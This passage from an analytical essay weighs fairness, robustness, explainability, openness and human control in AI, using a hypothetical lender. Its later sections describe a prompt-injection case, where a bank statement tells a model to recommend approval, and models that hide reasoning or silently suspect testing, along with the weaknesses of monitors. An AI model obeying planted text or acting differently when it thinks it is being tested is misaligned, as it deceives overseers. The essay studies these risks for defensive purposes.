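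This strongly supports the integrated view, but only in a narrow case. The developer must know each training example's group. The guarantee covers new mixtures of the same groups but not changes within them, as when a recession makes group 1's old payment records less informative. In Yang and colleagues' hospital study, the method helped close gaps on the original data, but removing demographic information from a model's features preserved fairness best at new sites. Minimizing the worst-off group's error is also one of the aims that Blum and colleagues found most vulnerable to poisoning, so training that protects a lender from a changing population may expose it to an attacker who can add records.

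The method also serves only one idea of fairness. It lowers the highest error rate but doesn't necessarily make the rates equal. If the lender reduced group 1's error rate from 12% to 8% and group 0's from 5% to 1%, the worst-off group would benefit, but the gap would still be 7 percentage points.

### Ignoring words that should not matter

Robustness to some kinds of altered input can also help fairness. In *Does Robustness Improve Fairness?*, Pruksachatkun, Krishna and colleagues (2021) trained models to keep the same answer when near-synonyms replace words in the input. One of their methods calculates an upper limit on the model's error across all permitted replacements and trains the model to lower it.

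They tested the methods on a model that flags toxic comments. Such models often flag harmless comments because they mention gay or transgender people. To measure unfairness, they added up how far each group's rates of correct and false flags differed from the overall rates. This total fell from 0.508 to 0.184, but a standard measure of how well the model ranked toxic comments above harmless ones also fell, from 0.957 to 0.913. With a different model and robustness method, unfairness fell from 0.553 to 0.286 and the ranking measure rose slightly, so reducing unfairness did not always make the ranking worse.

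The benefit was much smaller for a model that guessed people's occupations from their biographies, where the measure of unfairness fell from 0.131 to 0.127. It fell further, to 0.104, when the team also allowed swaps such as "he" for "she". On toxic comments, adding the same swaps gave less fair results than synonyms alone. Pruksachatkun and colleagues suggest this is because the swaps covered men and women but not sexual orientation or nonbinary people.

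These results are consistent with those of Xu and colleagues because the permitted alterations differ. Changing a few pixels has nothing to do with unequal treatment, so training a network to ignore such changes doesn't push it to treat classes more equally. Changing "waiter" to "waitress", however, alters a detail that a fair model should ignore. As Pruksachatkun and colleagues note, a model that detected no toxic comments would show no unfairness on their measure, because it would have no gap in correct flags. Some of the improvement could therefore come from a model that flags fewer comments for every group.

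### When each result applies

The results disagree much less once each has its conditions attached:

| Kind of robustness | Kind of fairness | Relation | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resistance to small changes in any input | Equal error rates between classes | Conflict, which better training can reduce | One class is more varied or harder to recognize |
| Resistance to changes in irrelevant words | Similar error rates for the groups that a text mentions | Support | The permitted changes cover the details that should not matter |
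| Resistance to poisoned records | Equalized odds, or the lowest error for the worst-off group | Conflict | An attacker controls some of the data and one group is small |
| Resistance to poisoned records | Demographic parity | Little conflict | The lender may randomize and use separate rules for each group |
| Stable performance at a new site | Equal error rates at the old site | Unreliable | The people, equipment or records differ between sites |
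| Stable performance when the mix of groups changes | Lowest error for the worst-off group | The same objective | The developer knows the groups and prevents memorization |

A lender mainly concerned about changes in who applies has good reason to work on fairness and robustness together. If brokers can influence its training records, it should check where those records come from before it tightens a fairness constraint, especially if one group is small. A lender that opens a branch in a new region needs to test fairness again there, even if its earlier results were good. Most of the experiments used photographs, X-rays, text or court records, so a lender can use them to decide which effects to test for, but not to predict how large those effects will be in its own data.

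## Whether openness and explanation weaken robustness

A lender that explains its refusals can face two separate problems. Its explanations may be unstable, so that two nearly identical applications receive quite different refusal letters. Its explanations, or other information it publishes, may also help someone attack the model. An unstable explanation can accompany a stable decision, so evidence about one problem doesn't settle the other.

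### Explanations that change when the decision does not

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, tested explanations of networks that classify photographs. Most of these explanations were maps showing how much each pixel mattered. In the simplest kind, the importance of a pixel is its gradient, meaning how fast the network's score would change if that pixel changed slightly. The team searched for the alteration $\delta$ of a photograph $x$ that did the most damage to its explanation $I$:

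$$\max_{\delta}\; D\big(I(x),\, I(x+\delta)\big) \quad \text{with } |\delta_i| \le \epsilon \text{ for every pixel } i \text{, and the same prediction}$$

Here $D$ measures how far apart two explanations are, and $\epsilon$ keeps the alteration too small for a person to notice.

Random noise alone disturbed the maps. When the team randomly brightened or darkened each pixel by 8 levels in 512 photographs, on average fewer than 30% of a photograph's 1,000 most important pixels stayed in the top 1,000. Deliberate alterations changed the maps far more. In one case the network still recognized a truck, but the pixels ranked most important were now in a cloud above the truck.

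Ghorbani and colleagues attribute the changed explanations to the network rather than to the explanation methods. Each map correctly described the network's sensitivities at that photograph, but the sensitivities had changed. When an input is altered by $\delta$, the gradient changes, to a first approximation, by $H\delta$, where $H$ is the matrix of the score's second derivatives. For a model that adds up its inputs with fixed weights, $H$ is zero, so no alteration can change the explanation. The instability also grows with the number of inputs. A photograph has many thousands of pixels and a loan form may have twenty entries, so a lender might see much less instability than occurred in these experiments.

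Even if its decisions are stable, the lender would still have to check that its reasons are too, because the alterations that most changed an explanation were mostly unrelated to those that most changed the prediction. It could make slightly altered copies of real applications and count how often the main reason for refusal changes.

### Whether robust models are easier to read

Training a network to resist attack seems to make its gradients easier for people to interpret. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) found in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that the gradients of adversarially trained networks matched the features people see in an image much better than those of ordinary networks.

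A simplified case in the same paper suggests why. One strong input matches the right answer 95% of the time, and many weak inputs are each barely related to the answer. A model that averages the weak inputs is right more than 99% of the time, but an attacker who shifts each of them slightly can push its accuracy below 1%. A model that uses only the strong input is right 95% of the time, with or without the attack. Tsipras and colleagues proved that, in this case, any model with 99% ordinary accuracy is right at most 19% of the time under attack. The robust model has lower ordinary accuracy, but its decisions are easy to explain because they depend on a single input.

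Robustness and gradients that match human perception may each promote the other. In *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022) trained networks directly to have such gradients, and the networks became more resistant to attack.

According to *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023), however, readability rose with robustness only up to an intermediate level and then fell. It is also unclear what "readable" means. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) warned that claims about robust networks matching human vision rested mostly on looking at pictures of their internal workings, and that a proper test would need human subjects. A tidy picture may not help anyone find a mistake. These results give the integrated view some support, but only for image networks.

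### Advice that has to jump

Some instability is unavoidable in explanations meant to tell people, such as refused applicants, what to change to get a different result. *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven, 2022) studies explanations that give each input a number, and sets two requirements for them. An explanation provides recourse if, whenever a person could make a change that gets the result they want, it points toward such a change. It is continuous if a small difference between two people's inputs never causes an abrupt change in the explanation.

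They proved under mild conditions that, for any way of measuring what the person wants, there is a model for which no explanation of this type meets both requirements.

One of their examples came from the third author's failed attempts to get a photograph accepted for a Dutch railway card. A website rejects pictures with too little contrast between the person and the background. Let $x$ be the brightness of the background minus the brightness of the person. In a version with invented numbers, the site accepts a picture if $x$ is at least 30 or at most −30, and an applicant can lighten or darken the background by up to 40.

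| Difference $x$ | Darkening the background | Lightening the background | The explanation $\varphi(x)$ must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| −15 | Works, by 15 | Would take 45, which is too much | Negative |
| 0 | Works, by 30 | Works, by 30 | Negative or positive, but not zero |
| 15 | Would take 45, which is too much | Works, by 15 | Positive |

The advice has to reverse somewhere between the first applicant and the third. A continuous function that is negative at −15 and positive at 15 must equal zero at some point in between. Zero means that changing the background will not help, but every applicant in that range could fix the picture that way. So the explanation either gives some applicant a zero when changing the background would help, or it jumps from negative to positive without passing through zero.

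If applicants could change the brightness by only 20, the contradiction would disappear. Those near the middle could not succeed, so an explanation of zero would be correct for them.

A jump does limited harm when two applicants with almost identical pictures receive opposite advice, because each can follow their own advice and succeed. Fokkema and colleagues therefore put recourse first. The jump matters more to someone who takes a second picture in slightly different light and is told to do the opposite of what she was told before.

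The theorem proves only that such models exist. An input for which more is always better, such as the number of payments made on time, does not cause this conflict by itself. A lender could face the conflict if it offers small unsecured loans and large secured ones, and its model gives the lowest scores to requests for amounts in between. One applicant should then ask for less, and another with a similar request should ask for more. Fokkema and colleagues expect to find problem cases in most models that aren't trivially simple, including neural networks and decision trees.

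Some explanations escape, and others give up one of the requirements:

| Explanation | Points to a change that works | Varies smoothly |
|---|---|---|
| The smallest single change that would reverse the decision | Always, if one is within reach | Not for every model |
| SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient around the applicant | Not for every model | Always |
| The smallest single change, when any blend of two approved applications would also be approved | Always, if one is within reach | Always |
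| A list of every change that would work | Always, if one is within reach | Easier to achieve, with continuity redefined for lists |
| A change in a more abstract input, such as "contrast" | Always, if one is within reach | Yes, for a model that is linear in that input |

The list is probably the most practical option for a lender, which could tell an applicant to ask for either a smaller loan or a larger one. But a full list also reveals more about the model's decision boundary, which may help someone trying to get around it.

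### What explanations give away

An attacker can use explanations to build a copy of a model. In a model that adds up weighted inputs, the gradient is the list of weights, so a single explanation that gives the exact gradient can reveal them all. *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018) showed that explanations also make more complicated models easier to copy. Copying a small network that recognizes handwritten digits with 95% accuracy took 10 answers with gradients and 1,000 without. For two larger image networks, gradients reduced the number of answers needed only about tenfold. Smoothing the gradients, as some explanation methods do, barely protected the models.

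The explanations in these experiments gave the copier a number for every pixel. A lender's refusal letter that names two main reasons reveals far less about the model, and an ordinary applicant receives only one letter. An online tool that shows how each entry on the application form changes the score is much closer to the experiments, so the lender would have reason to limit how often one person can use it.

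A copy mostly hurts the owner's business, but it also threatens robustness when an attacker tests alterations on it. Without sending the lender any suspicious applications, the attacker can find alterations that fool the copy, and alterations that fool one model often fool another. Tsipras and colleagues attribute this to ordinary training, in which models trained on similar data come to rely on the same weak inputs.

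### The security case for openness

Sanderson and colleagues describe how some attackers learn about a model by probing it, without being told how it works. They also compare hidden AI systems with closed-source software, where critics call reliance on attackers' ignorance "security through obscurity".

Research on adversarial attacks offers some evidence for critics of secrecy. Tsipras and colleagues note that many proposed methods of robust training proved ineffective when other researchers examined them. If the inventors had kept their methods secret, customers might have gone on trusting defenses that did not work.

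Outside experts and attackers can both use published details, so much depends on who finds a flaw first. Suppose $n_d$ defenders and $n_a$ attackers are looking for the same flaw, and each finds it at a constant rate, $r_d$ or $r_a$. The chance that a defender gets there first is

$$\frac{n_d\, r_d}{n_d\, r_d + n_a\, r_a}$$

If a company publishes everything, and 80 defenders and 20 attackers search equally well, the chance that a defender finds a flaw first is 80%. Suppose the company instead shows the details only to three auditors. If secrecy makes the 20 attackers five times slower, the auditors have a 43% chance of being first. If it makes them fifty times slower, the chance is 88%. In this example, secrecy works better than openness only if it makes the attackers at least about 27 times slower.

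These numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on the 80 volunteers. A widely used model may attract that many, but a small lender's model may attract plenty of brokers and almost no researchers. With five volunteers, openness gives the defenders a 20% chance, and secrecy does better even if it only halves the attackers' speed. The argument from open-source software is therefore much stronger for famous systems than for obscure ones. It also assumes that the owner can fix a flaw once someone reports it.

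### Copying a model through its answers

The current dispute over copying concerns distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, and does not depend on explanations. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports that Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, corporate disclosures and other documents and found that distillation had spread from academic experiments to mainstream industrial use. In one project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, turned them into 10,750 examples in two languages, and used those to train a model made by Alibaba.

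Distillation is not illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' output to build competing systems. In July 2026, American officials told their Chinese counterparts that some distillation could amount to theft of intellectual property. The Chinese officials defended it as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against actual theft. A US official said Washington sees industrial-scale distillation as the main reason that Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, reports that prominent American developers, in turn, now build products on Chinese open models.

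The dispute matters for robustness mainly because it shows how little a company can keep secret once it sells answers. Withholding explanations would not have prevented any of this. A company could make copying harder by hiding the steps its model takes to reach an answer, but honest users need those steps to check the answer.

Owners can also try to prove afterwards that a model was copied. Duddu and colleagues describe watermarking, in which a developer plants unusual examples in the training data so that it can later recognize a stolen model, and fingerprinting, which compares two finished models for signs that one came from the other. A thief may alter the copy to hide its origin, and a dishonest company may falsely accuse a rival of copying. Neither method stops an attacker from practicing attacks on a copy in private.

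### Open weights

Publishing a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, is the most drastic form of openness. The Chinese company Moonshot did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026, after removing material about cyberattacks from the training data. The removal lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). The previous model had scored 33%, so the removal reversed only about a sixth of the increase.

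Publishing the weights makes that claim easier to check. When Moonshot announced the model, Maier (2026) pointed out in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that nobody outside the company could verify its figures until the weights were available. Outsiders can now do so, but they can also train the model further, perhaps restoring some of the missing skills, and Moonshot cannot recall or repair the copies they have downloaded. Much of the risk is to other people's software rather than to the model itself, so a company that tests only its own system's robustness would miss it.

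Open weights do not make a model transparent in every respect. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. Having the weights lets an attacker search for inputs that fool the model, but it is much less help to an auditor who wants to know whether the training data left out some group of people. The lender could instead publish its data sources and error rates but not its weights.

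The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores AI developers on how much they disclose. Overall measures of openness like this one call for caution because a total score can't show whether a company has released the information that the public needs or the information that attackers want.

### Disclosure to auditors alone

A company can avoid some of the conflict by giving different people different access. OpenAI has limited use of its cybersecurity model to vetted users, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* (2026). Sanderson and colleagues propose telling trusted parties more, which would extend this approach to information, for example by opening a system to an auditor. EU law already lets an authority or court see trade secrets that a refused applicant may not see.

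How well this works depends on the information:

| Information | What it offers the public | What it offers an attacker | Who could receive it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rates for each group | Evidence of unfairness | Very little | Everyone |
| Reasons for one refusal | A way to contest it or plan a new application | Something, if brokers collect many letters | The applicant |
| Exact gradients for any input | A detailed test of the model | A cheap way to copy it | Auditors, with a record of their queries |
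| Training records | The source of a bias | Personal data, and clues for an attack | Auditors |
| Weights | Independent research | Unlimited private practice | Auditors, or everyone if misuse would do little harm |

Publishing error rates hardly conflicts with robustness. Disclosing gradients and training records does, but letting only auditors see them removes most of the conflict, as long as the auditors keep the material safe. This restriction does not work for the reasons an application was refused, because the applicant needs to know them.

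When a lender shows its model only to auditors, the public also loses the scrutiny of other people who might have examined it. Three auditors may share the same training and overlook the same flaw, and if the lender chooses and pays them, they have a reason not to examine the model too closely. The audit that led three companies to improve their face-analysis software came from researchers who did not need the companies' permission. The lender could keep some of this outside pressure by letting outsiders submit test applications and publish what they find, after a delay long enough for the lender to repair any weakness that brokers could exploit.

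## Whether people can control what they do not understand

A lender can keep its model's details from brokers and the public, but its own staff must still be able to correct or stop the model. Many people assume that staff can do this only if they understand how the model works, which would mean that controllability depends on explainability.

In 2019, an expert committee set up by China's Ministry of Science and Technology published its *Governance Principles for a New Generation of Artificial Intelligence*. Unlike the OECD and NIST lists, the document has a heading for controllability, shared with safety. The text under that heading calls for continual improvement in transparency, explainability, reliability and controllability. The committee's *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2021) make controllability and trustworthiness one of six basic requirements. Under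 these norms, AI must always remain under human control. People must be able to decline an AI service, leave an interaction with AI or halt a system at any time, and they could do all three without knowing how the system works.

### Stopping a machine that nobody understands

The lender's model can meet ISO/IEC's conditions for controllability even if nobody there can explain it. It is enough that a manager can switch the model off and send every application to loan officers. To know when to do so, the manager needs only a sign of trouble, such as a refusal rate that jumps from 45% to 70% in one morning.

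Stopping is the crudest kind of control, however, and other kinds require more knowledge:

| What staff want to do | What they need to know | Do they need an explanation? |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the model | That something is wrong | No |
| Raise or lower the cut-off | How repayment varies with the score | No, past records are enough |
| Reverse one refusal | The facts of the applicant's case | Sometimes, to see which entry to check |
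| Repair a fault | What causes it | Usually, unless trial and error is cheap |

A lender without explanations of its model's decisions may have to shut down the whole model to deal with a fault that affects only seasonal workers. With an explanation, it could send those applicants to a loan officer and leave the model running for everyone else.

Understanding does not guarantee control either. Let $t_n$ be the time staff need to notice a fault, $t_d$ the time to decide what to do and $t_s$ the time to carry out the stop. They can prevent the harm only if

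$$t_n + t_d + t_s < t_h$$

where $t_h$ is the time between a faulty decision and harm that nobody can undo. Imagine that the lender has documented every part of its model, which approves ten loans a minute and pays each one within 30 seconds. If staff take 20 minutes to notice a fault, 9 to decide and 1 to stop the model, nearly 300 loans will already have gone out. Better documentation might shorten the nine minutes, but holding each payment for an hour would let staff cancel all of the loans.

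Some systems must act before a person has time to decide what to do. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, discuss systems that steer aircraft away from a collision. In a split-second emergency, pilots defer to the system by default, although they can override it. Most of the control comes earlier, from the engineers who design the system and the pilots who check before a flight that it will let them do what they ought to do.

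### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven wrote in response to a debate about autonomous weapons. Campaigners and many governments agreed that weapons should stay under "meaningful human control", but nobody had a detailed theory of what that meant. Meaningful control had to involve more than having a person present, because someone who presses a button by reflex when a light goes on controls very little.

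Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven took their answer from philosophical work on when people are responsible for their own actions. A man with a severe fear of open spaces may see that someone in the street needs help and still be unable to go out. His mind causes his behavior, but the behavior doesn't respond to his reasons. They think a machine can be out of control in the same way, and they set two necessary conditions for meaningful control.

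**Tracking** requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the relevant facts. The test is what the system would do if those reasons or facts were different. One of their examples is a program that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs. It gave good results, but it was detecting the snow that appeared behind most of the wolves. It would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. A lending model that relies on postcodes has the same defect. An applicant's score should fall if she starts missing payments, but not change if she only moves house.

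**Tracing** requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also be in a position to understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for it. Suppose the engineers at a software firm know that their lending model fails in recessions but think the bank is responsible for how it is used. The bank's managers accept responsibility for the loans but believe the model works in all conditions. The model is not under meaningful control, even though everyone is acting in good faith, because no one person meets both requirements.

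The two conditions depend on the other four properties in different ways:

| | Tracking | Tracing |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Essential, because the system must respond correctly when conditions change | Not required, but someone must know where it ends |
| Fairness | Required if equal treatment is among the relevant reasons | Not required |
| Transparency | Needed to show that the system meets the condition | Essential, because someone must know the system's abilities and limits |
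| Explainability | One way to find a failure | Needed for the system's general behavior, not for every decision |

Explainability matters less than is commonly assumed. An explanation could reveal that the wolf detector relies on snow, but so could testing it on a few photographs of huskies in the snow. For tracing, a manager needs to know that the lender's model is unreliable for people with short credit histories, and good tests can show this.

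Meaningful control doesn't make a system fair. A commander who uses a weapon knowing that it cannot distinguish civilians from soldiers has control of it and is guilty of an unlawful attack. Likewise, if a lender orders its model to refuse group 1 and the model does so, the model is controllable but unfair. The conditions for meaningful control are also hard to test as they stand. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people will disagree about which reasons are relevant, and that someone has to decide how reliable a system's response to those reasons must be.

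### Whether human overseers notice mistakes

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 policies that rely on people to oversee algorithms in government. The policies assume that people can do this effectively, but Green argues that the evidence shows they often cannot. Having a human reviewer also makes a faulty algorithm look safe and lets the agency and its supplier blame the reviewer when it fails.

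Green would shift the burden to institutions. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that its proposed form of oversight works, and the public could review both before the agency went ahead. American policy has mostly kept to the older approach. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes human review as the default safeguard in the current wave of rules for public agencies, including the White House's National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence and new state legislation.

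Green's criticism applies best to officials who review decisions one at a time. It applies less well to a manager who watches refusal rates and can suspend the model, because that manager doesn't have to judge individual cases better than the model does.

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, asked people to judge the tone of reviews and answer law-school admission questions with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong. The explanations improved the joint accuracy of person and AI no more than showing how confident the AI was.

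*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2023) reports a more hopeful result. In five studies, 731 participants looked for the exit of a maze with advice from a simulated AI. Explanations reduced uncritical acceptance of the advice when the maze was hard and the explanation was easy to check. People also relied less on wrong advice when they could earn more by being right. The paper concludes that people weigh the effort of checking against what they gain from it.

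The two findings are consistent if an explanation helps only when checking it takes less work than doing the task again. A loan officer can compare "missed payment in March" with a bank statement in a minute. She can check little in a chart of forty factors that each moved the score slightly, but she may take it as a sign that the assessment was thorough. A lender that wants its reviewers to be critical should therefore measure how often they catch planted errors, with and without the explanations it plans to give them.

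### Overrides that narrowed and widened a racial gap

Even overseers who do step in may make decisions less fair. Two American field studies point in opposite directions.

In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues studied workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who decide which reports of child mistreatment to investigate. A tool gives each report a risk score based on public records. The researchers examined four years of decisions and interviewed the workers. If the county had followed the tool alone, the share of Black children investigated would have been 20 percentage points higher than the share of white children. The workers' decisions cut that difference to 9 points.

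The workers did this by looking at the whole case and allowing for the tool's limitations. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), a summary by the research group GroupLens, describes one worker who searched criminal and medical records only for signs that the parents abused drugs. The worker thought a prison term from ten years ago "has nothing to do with what's going on today". Workers like this one need to know what kinds of records the tool uses, but not how it combines them into a score.

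A 2011 Kentucky law required judges to consult a risk score before setting bail and recommended release without cash bail for defendants at low or moderate risk. Judges could override the recommendation, and they often did. According to the American Constitution Society (2018), the release rate for these defendants rose by 4 percentage points, from 63% to 67%, but would have risen by 37 points if judges had always followed the recommendation.

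Albright (2019), in *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score*, found that the racial gap in bail decisions grew after the law took effect, partly because judges in mostly white counties changed their practice more than judges elsewhere. Individual judges were also more likely to override the lenient recommendation for Black defendants at moderate risk than for similar white defendants at the same risk level.

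*Are Algorithms Increasing Bias?*, an article on the Kentucky Law Journal's website, attributes the disparities to the tools and calls for more research, training for judges and perhaps rebuilding the algorithm. Of these, training addresses Albright's finding most directly, because a better score would not prevent judges from treating two people with the same score differently.

The studies also use different baselines. Cheng and colleagues compared the workers with an algorithm acting alone, while Albright compared bail decisions before and after a change in the law. A county's workers could therefore be fairer than the tool alone and still become fairer by using it. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in child welfare, supports the claim that a tool can make workers fairer. Workers who saw an algorithm's risk scores halved the disparities in harm to children by race, ethnicity,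 gender and income, compared with workers who did not. Black children with low scores also faced less unnecessary investigation.

The effect of overrides on a gap depends on who benefits from them. The hypothetical lender's model refuses 60% of group 1 and 30% of group 0, a gap of 30 points. Two loan officers each review 1,000 refusals and approvals from either group and reverse 140 refusals:

| | Refusals reversed in group 1 | Refusals reversed in group 0 | Final refusal rates | Gap |
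|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officer A | 100 | 40 | 50% and 26% | 24 points |
| Officer B | 40 | 100 | 56% and 20% | 36 points |

A regulator who only counted overrides would see no difference between the officers. The lender has to record overrides by group and later check how many of the people approved through an override repaid, because a narrower gap between groups doesn't by itself show that the officers chose well.

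Judges' incentives also matter. In later work on Kentucky, Albright separates two effects of a recommendation. It may change what judges predict, or it may change the consequences they face for a mistake, because a judge who followed the recommendation is easier to defend if a released defendant commits a crime. The Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides how algorithms and humans interact in judges decisions about bail* explains that the effects could be separated because Kentucky had used risk scores since 1976, so judges already had predictions when the recommendations were introduced. Lenient bail became more common for lower-risk cases, as one would expect if the recommendations changed the consequences of mistakes.

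The same pressure could lead a loan officer to confirm the model's refusals even when she has a clear explanation, a working override button and good reasons to use it. She would be held responsible if she approved someone the model refused and the loan went bad, whereas the lender would never find out that a refusal she confirmed was wrong.

### Whose influence a system should resist

Robustness and controllability seem to conflict, because a robust system keeps its behavior despite attempts to change it, and control requires that people can change it. A lending model that nobody could alter would be safe from tampering by brokers, but the lender could not correct it.

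The conflict between robustness and control mostly disappears once the lender specifies who should be able to change the model's behavior. The risk manager's instructions should take effect at once, while brokers' tricks should not work. Robustness then protects control, because a manager does not really control a model that brokers can also manipulate.

OpenAI's Model Spec applies this idea to language models through its levels of authority. In the 2025 version, text that a model reads in a file, on a web page or in another program's output has no authority by default. Suppose the lender uses a language model to read bank statements, and an applicant's statement contains a line telling the model to recommend approval. The model should treat the line as information about the document, and perhaps as a sign of fraud. If the lender put the same line in the model's instructions, the model should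 normally follow it.

Such rules help only if the model can tell who is speaking. Any channel that lets managers correct a model is also a target for someone who steals a manager's password, and extra identity checks make an emergency stop slower. The lender can reduce this conflict by demanding more proof for more dangerous requests:

| Request | Who may make it | What happens if an impostor succeeds |
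|---|---|---|
| Pause the model | Any loan officer | Applicants wait |
| Restart the model | Two managers | A faulty model runs again |
| Change the cut-off or retrain | Two managers, with a permanent record | Bad loans, or a bias that is hard to find |

The case is harder when the authorized people are wrong, because the Model Spec tells models to cooperate with correction even then. The best argument for this is that a model with a serious fault may be just as confident as a sound one, so a model's confidence is poor evidence that it is right in the cases where correction matters. The drawback is that a good model will sometimes let people make it worse.

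A model can cooperate with correction without obeying every order. It can accept being stopped by anyone with the authority to stop it and still refuse to help with a crime, as the Spec's red-line principles require. But people who are authorized to retrain a model can train these refusals out of it, so protection against bad controllers has to come from outside the system, for example from courts and regulators.

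### Reading a model's internal activity

Overseers of advanced language models increasingly want to know what a model is computing as well as what it writes. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) uses "monitorability" to mean how well people can tell, from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it works as intended. A monitor that detects a mistake or an unauthorized action can trigger an automatic safeguard or alert a person. Monitorability is therefore the part of controllability that depends most on explanation.

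Reading a model's written reasoning is the simplest method, but that reasoning can omit what influenced an answer. The method may also be getting less useful. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

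The alternative is to examine activations, the lists of numbers that a network computes as it works. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a language model to translate these numbers into ordinary text. One copy, $V$, turns an activation $h$ into a description. The other, $R$, sees only the description and tries to recover the activation. Training reduces the difference between the original and the recovered version:

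$$\min_{V,R}\; \mathbb{E}_h\big[\,d\big(h,\; R(V(h))\big)\big]$$

Recovery is harder when a description leaves out something important, so training pushes the pair to include it. The formula doesn't require the description to be readable or true, but in practice the descriptions read as plausible interpretations and became more informative as training went on.

During Anthropic's pre-release checks on Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. This matters for oversight because a model may behave differently when it believes it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues confirmed their findings with independent methods. They also found that AI agents given the tool were better at investigating a deliberately misaligned model than agents with other tools.

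Independent confirmation is important because a plausible description can be meaningless. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found brain activity that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures, because it ran many comparisons without correcting for chance. Méloux and colleagues report that several popular methods of interpreting networks can likewise produce convincing explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. They want researchers to test each explanation against a definite alternative and state how uncertain it is. An overseer could start by running the same method on an untrained network and discarding any kind of finding that also appears there.

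Developers have lowered their ambitions for understanding models. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Nanda, Engels and colleagues explain that Google DeepMind's team had moved from trying to reverse-engineer networks toward solving practical problems. Anthropic's team announced a similar change a year later. Lindsey writes that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating its internal activity into text is proving workable. Anthropic now uses such tools to monitor models in use, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a main line of defense.

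Even an accurate monitor can overwhelm the people who respond to it. Suppose AI agents at a company take a million actions a day, of which 10 are harmful, and a monitor catches 90% of harmful actions but also flags 0.1% of harmless ones. Staff receive 9 real warnings and about 1,000 false ones, so the share of warnings that are real is

$$\frac{9}{9 + 1{,}000} \approx 0.9\%$$

Because dismissing a warning is right 99% of the time, reviewers are likely to make a habit of it and miss the warnings that matter. The company could filter the warnings first with a second, more expensive check, or have the monitor pause risky actions automatically and leave the rest for later review.

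Outsiders can rarely tell how well these controls work. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes regularly publishing a measure of how well people oversee AI agents' actions on the company's systems, with independent evaluators inside the company to verify it. The public could use this figure without understanding the models, but would need to know how many harmful actions the monitors missed. The company can estimate that only by planting harmful actions and counting how many its overseers catch.

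## Whether the conflicts can be avoided

When two properties conflict, the lender has to decide whether to accept the conflict or look for a better method. Looking is pointless if someone has proved that no method can avoid the conflict. But if the conflict comes from a particular technique, dataset or way of measuring, a different choice might remove it.

### A conflict within fairness

The best-known proof of an unavoidable conflict concerns fairness alone. It arose from a dispute over COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. The news organization ProPublica found that among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a high-risk rating. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova,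 2017) showed that both could be right, because if the groups reoffend at different rates, equally reliable ratings must have different error rates.

The proof only requires counting. Suppose the lender's model flags some applicants as likely defaulters. Of the $N$ applicants in a group, a share $p$, called the base rate, would default. The model misses a share FNR of them (the false negative rate), so it correctly flags $(1-\text{FNR})\,pN$ people. Its precision, PPV, is the share of flagged people who would default, so for each person it flags correctly, it wrongly flags $(1-\text{PPV})/\text{PPV}$ good payers. Dividing the number of wrongly flagged people by the $(1-p)N$ good payers gives the false positive rate:

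$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}}\cdot(1-\text{FNR})$$

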